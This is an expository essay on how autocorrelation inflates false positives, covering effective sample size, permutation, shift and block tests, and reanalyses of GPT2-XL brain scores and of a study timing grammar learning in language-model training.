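In a first-order autoregressive series, each value equals the previous value multiplied by a constant a, plus new random noise. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of a, and values k steps apart have a correlation of a^k. Suppose a researcher correlates this series with an unrelated one whose neighbours have a correlation of b. The result depends on the products of the paired values, and two products k steps apart have a correlation of (ab)^k. Adding these correlations over all pairs of products multiplies the variance by

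1 + 2 × [ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …] = (1 + ab) ÷ (1 − ab)

This is the design effect, so for n points

effective sample size = n(1 − ab) ÷ (1 + ab)

With n = 500 and a = b = 0.9, the effective sample size is about 52. A correlation of 0.2 between the two series has a naive p-value below 0.0001 and a corrected one of about 0.15. The naive test would reject about 53 percent of true null hypotheses at the 0.05 threshold.

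As in Moulton's formula, the reduction in effective sample size depends on the product of two correlations. If either series has no autocorrelation, the naive test is about right, however smooth the other series is. The formula is sensitive to small errors in a and b, and estimates of both tend to be too low in short series. If the true values are both 0.95, the 500 points are equivalent to only 26 independent ones.

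When a and b reach 1, the formula gives an effective sample size of zero. Each series is then a random walk, in which every step adds to all the previous ones. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that unrelated series of this kind often have large correlations, which he called nonsense correlations. His best-known example was a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) reports that later work found the correlation between two long, independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, which longer series don't reduce.

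### Random splits and the brain score of GPT2-XL

A brain score measures how well a model's activations predict held-out recordings of brain activity. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of recordings, and GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest. On one dataset it explained all the variance that was not noise. They took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word.

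Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Their main dataset comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. Nine people read 96 passages of four sentences in one experiment, and six people read 72 passages of three or four sentences in another. The scanner took one image after each sentence.

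Earlier analyses had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training set, with similar brain activity. A regression could score well by identifying the passage, much as a probe can identify the response that a token came from. Feghhi and colleagues instead used contiguous splits, which, like grouped cross-validation, keep each passage in a single set.

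The change reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. Early and late layers scored highest with random splits, and middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second. Neighbouring layers have similar scores too, so these correlations rest on far fewer independent points than the model has layers. But even without a significance test, it is clear that a researcher who used random splits to find the most brain-like layer would have chosen one of the worst.

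Feghhi and colleagues then built a null model with no linguistic content. It gives each passage its own set of numbers, which change gradually from one sentence to the next and are unrelated to those of any other passage. With random splits, this model beat GPT2-XL in both experiments and accounted for 82 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first and 63 percent in the second. With contiguous splits it can't predict anything, because the regression was fitted without any of the test passage's numbers.

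The problem was even worse in a dataset of people listening to stories. With random splits, the null model explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL did not predict significantly better than a constant in any of the 60 brain regions after correction for multiple tests. That test treated 1,317 successive scans as independent, which normally produces too many positive results, but there were still none.

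### What predicts new passages

GPT2-XL still predicts some brain activity in passages that the regression has not seen. Feghhi and colleagues added simpler features one at a time to find out how much of this prediction requires anything more complex. The table shows the percentage of variance explained in held-out passages. Each combined row gives the best combination that includes the most recently added feature.

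| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| Sentence length and position | 1.34 | 3.14 |
| Adding word embeddings that ignore context | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| Adding word senses and sentence structure | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| Adding GPT2-XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Adding GPT2-XL to the simpler features explains another 0.51 percentage points of the total variance in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second. These percentages are low partly because the total includes noise in the scans. Comparing the rows is more informative. When Feghhi and colleagues chose the best combination for each voxel separately, length, position and context-free word embeddings accounted for 81 and 90 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments.

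GPT2-XL had a small advantage in this comparison because its best layer was chosen using the test data, but the features for sentence structure come from a language model's activations, so they are not a fully independent alternative. In earlier studies, an untrained GPT2-XL had also predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Sentence length and position accounted for practically all of that success, which removes the main evidence that the model's architecture is brain-like before training.

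Feghhi and colleagues warn that the gap between simple and complex features may be larger in datasets with many hours of recordings per person. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) used such a dataset in *LITcoder*, a software library for these analyses. Eight people each listened to about six hours of stories, and larger models in the Pythia family predicted their brain activity better than smaller ones. But the test data came from one ten-minute story that all eight people heard, so error bars based on differences between people do not show whether the ranking would hold for another story.

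*LITcoder* also includes a temporal baseline of vectors that resemble their neighbours but carry no linguistic information. On two other story datasets, with 18 and 49 listeners, random splits gave much higher scores than contiguous blocks. Removing the scans next to each boundary lowered the scores further. Blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, and predictions improved when the regression included the preceding 9 to 12 seconds of text. The first scans in a test block can therefore reflect words from the end of a training block, so a contiguous split alone does not completely separate training and test data.

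### Shuffles, shifts, blocks and swapped sessions

Contiguous splits stop a regression from identifying passages, but researchers still need to know what score to expect by chance. An ordinary permutation test shuffles the points of one series, which is valid only if those points are exchangeable. In November 2026, Zhu and Xie showed that this test fails badly for random walks. They simulated 300 independent pairs at each of three lengths and tested every pair with 199 shuffles, using a correlation measure that also detects curved relationships.

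| Points in each series | False positives for random walks | False positives for their separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 5.0% |

Shuffling one series removes its slow movements, so the shuffled correlations are far too small, as in the Mantel test with smooth maps. Zhu and Xie proved that the false positive rate approaches 100 percent as the random walks get longer.

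Shuffling can be unjustified even when neighbouring points are uncorrelated, because they can still be dependent in other ways. In *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, Romano and Tirlea (2020) found that shuffling tests of a single series' autocorrelation can then reject far too often, even in long series.

A circular shift moves one whole series forward by a random number of steps and puts the points that run off the end at the beginning. This preserves the order of the points except at the join. The method relies on the series being stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2026) proved in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that, under this assumption, shifting one series against another limits the rate of false positives.

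Small shifts are a problem because they leave the two series almost aligned. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on recordings from 121 people listening to a story. In five-second windows, circular shifts gave a reference distribution that was not centred on zero and had a second peak at high correlations. The loudness of speech stays autocorrelated for about 2.5 seconds, so 100 usable shifts require at least four and a quarter minutes of data.

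Block permutation cuts a series into long stretches and shuffles them. It assumes that the blocks are exchangeable and that dependence across their borders is negligible. In the example with 500 points and correlations of 0.9, blocks of ten points would still give roughly 13 percent false positives, while blocks of 50 would give roughly 6 percent. Longer blocks preserve more of the autocorrelation but leave fewer ways to shuffle them.

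Swapping whole sessions pairs the brain recording from one session with the text from another, or a measurement from one training run with a different measurement from another run. Each series stays intact, so the method works with any form of autocorrelation. It assumes that the sessions are exchangeable, meaning that any recording could equally well have belonged to any text. Geirnaert and colleagues recommend a similar method, which compares each stretch of recording with speech from elsewhere in the same recording or from a similar one. The main drawback of swapping sessions is the number of sessions it needs. Three sessions can be paired in only six ways, so p cannot be below 0.17, while five sessions allow a p-value as low as 0.008.

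### Why shifts fail under trends

Many measurements from a training run rise or fall throughout it, so they are not stationary. Suppose a researcher has 200 checkpoints at which two unrelated measurements both rise in a straight line. Their correlation is 1. If the researcher shifts one of them by a fraction f of the run, its last and highest values reappear at the beginning, and the correlation becomes

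1 − 6f(1 − f)

Shifting by a quarter of the run gives a correlation of −0.125, and shifting by half gives −0.5. No shift gives a correlation as high as that of the unshifted data, so p = 1/200, or 0.005, even though the measurements are unrelated. Block permutation fails for the same reason, because late blocks have higher values than early ones, so the blocks are not exchangeable.

Session swapping can handle a trend that all runs share. If both measurements rise in every run, they also correlate in the swapped pairs, so the real pairs do not stand out. One can also analyse the change from one checkpoint to the next. This restored the correct false positive rate in Zhu and Xie's simulation, but they point out that it tests a different relationship, between changes in the measurements instead of their levels.

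| Rearrangement | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling single points | Points are exchangeable | Fails when both series are autocorrelated |
| Circular shift | The series is stationary | Fails under trends, and small shifts change little |
| Block permutation | Blocks are exchangeable and nearly independent | Fails under trends or when blocks are short |
| Swapping sessions | Sessions are exchangeable | Needs at least four sessions to reach p < 0.05 |

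Researchers can avoid these assumptions if they randomised the factor themselves. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, recommend redrawing the factor with the procedure the experiment used. For example, if a computer chose the order of the passages at random, a researcher can draw new orders and leave the brain recording unchanged. The test is then exact, even if the recording has autocorrelation or a trend. When the stimuli depend on a subject's earlier responses, the new draw must also be consistent with everything that happened later. In Harris and Miller's simulations, redrawing from past events alone gave too many false positives for one of two statistics.

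### Eight language models against temporal controls

Jia's *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (June 2026) applied several of these ideas to eight small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and three sets of brain recordings from people listening to stories or a podcast or watching films. Jia tested all predictions on contiguous blocks of held-out data and compared each model's score with those of control features, including circularly shifted features, random features with matching autocorrelation, and features shuffled in blocks within a story.

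Only 67 of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic quantity met the criterion for beating the controls, with 38 of 144 in one dataset, 29 of 144 in another and none in the third. These 67 are far from independent, because they come from the recordings of fewer than 20 people and all involve two of the six linguistic quantities (changes in meaning and the updating of context).

Averages over participants show no general advantage:

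| Dataset | Participants | Average correlation with brain activity | Difference from the strongest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Treebank | 10 | 0.006 (−0.003 to 0.014) | −0.067 (−0.215 to −0.001) |
| MEG-MASC | 11 | 0.000 (−0.003 to 0.003) | −0.063 (−0.223 to −0.004) |
| Podcast ECoG | 8 | 0.003 (−0.005 to 0.012) | −0.044 (−0.201 to 0.000) |

Jia compared each score with the best available control, and the best of several noisy scores is high by luck, so the negative differences do not mean that language models are worse than random features. If a model and nine controls were all equally good, the model would score about 1.5 standard deviations below the best control on average. The intervals are also so lopsided that one or two people probably account for most of each average. In comparisons with one type of control at a time, the models had a slight advantage over circular shifts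 (0.002) and none over the other four types shown.

The near-zero correlations in the third column make this a weak test of whether language models and brains have anything in common. In the Brain Treebank data, a check for responses to the start of each word succeeded in only five of 30 cases in the first tenth of a second. The brain certainly responds to words, so the analysis often misses a basic signal and could easily miss a subtler one.

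In the reanalyses, language models still predict brain recordings modestly under contiguous splits in some datasets. In the reading experiments, most of this predictive power comes from sentence length, position and the meanings of individual words. Larger models do better on brain recordings from long stories, which suggests that these features don't explain all of it, but that result needs to be checked on more test stories and against the same simple features.

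### Exposure and the learning of grammar

A training run also produces a sequence, and a researcher may want to know why a model learns some items earlier than others. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (June 2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues asked whether exposure explains when a model learns a grammatical rule. They trained a 60-million-parameter model three times and saved it every 100 steps for 2,000 steps. They tested each checkpoint on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

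They extracted a critical phrase from each pair, in this case "this sketch" or "this sketches". An example counted as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text. The statistic was the lag between the checkpoints at which accuracy first reached 80 percent on exposed examples and on the others.

Muckatira and colleagues randomly reassigned examples between the two groups, because shuffling or shifting the checkpoints would not work when they are strongly autocorrelated and accuracy has a trend. They drew 1,000 random splits with the same group sizes and recomputed both learning curves for each. Every example kept its results from all 20 checkpoints in their original order, so the curves from the random splits had the same kind of autocorrelation and trend as the real ones.

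| Grammatical contrast | Lag in steps | Runs with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| Raising with "there" | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

Muckatira and colleagues describe delayed learning across five contrasts, but they kept only contrasts that passed this test in at least two runs. The fair count is five of the six eligible contrasts. The three runs add little evidence about the examples, because a group of examples that happens to be easy will probably be easy in every run.

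The test accounts for dependence between checkpoints but not between examples. A program generated BLiMP's sentences from templates and word lists. Examples with the same critical phrase always have the same exposure and are likely to become easy at about the same time. Reassigning these examples separately breaks up the clusters and makes the random lags too small. The problem is probably worst for the contrast with "there". Its critical phrases, such as "There is soon to", leave out the nouns that distinguish the sentences, so many examples may share a few phrases.

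Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are exposed and accuracy rises by five points per checkpoint near the threshold. If the examples are independent, random splits produce lags with a standard deviation of about 85 steps. If shared phrases create a design effect of 3, the standard deviation rises to about 145 steps. A lag of 500 steps would be convincing in both cases, but a lag of 200 would be 2.4 standard deviations from zero in the first case and only 1.4 in the second. Most of the published lags would therefore remain convincing under moderate clustering. Reassigning whole phrases instead of single examples would show whether they do, provided there are enough different phrases.

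Even then, the result would not show that exposure causes earlier learning. Phrases that appear in the training text tend to contain common words, and a model probably learns the grammar of common words first. The random splits mix common and rare words in both groups, so they cannot rule out this explanation. The definition of exposure also covers all 2,000 steps, so a phrase that first appeared at step 1,900 counts as exposed even if the model had mastered it at step 800.

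A better control would use text that the model never read. If the training text was a random slice of C4, a large collection of web text, the researchers could take a second slice of the same length and find the phrases that occur in only one of the two. Phrases from the two slices should be equally common on average, so if the model learned the phrases from its training slice earlier, exposure would be the likely reason.
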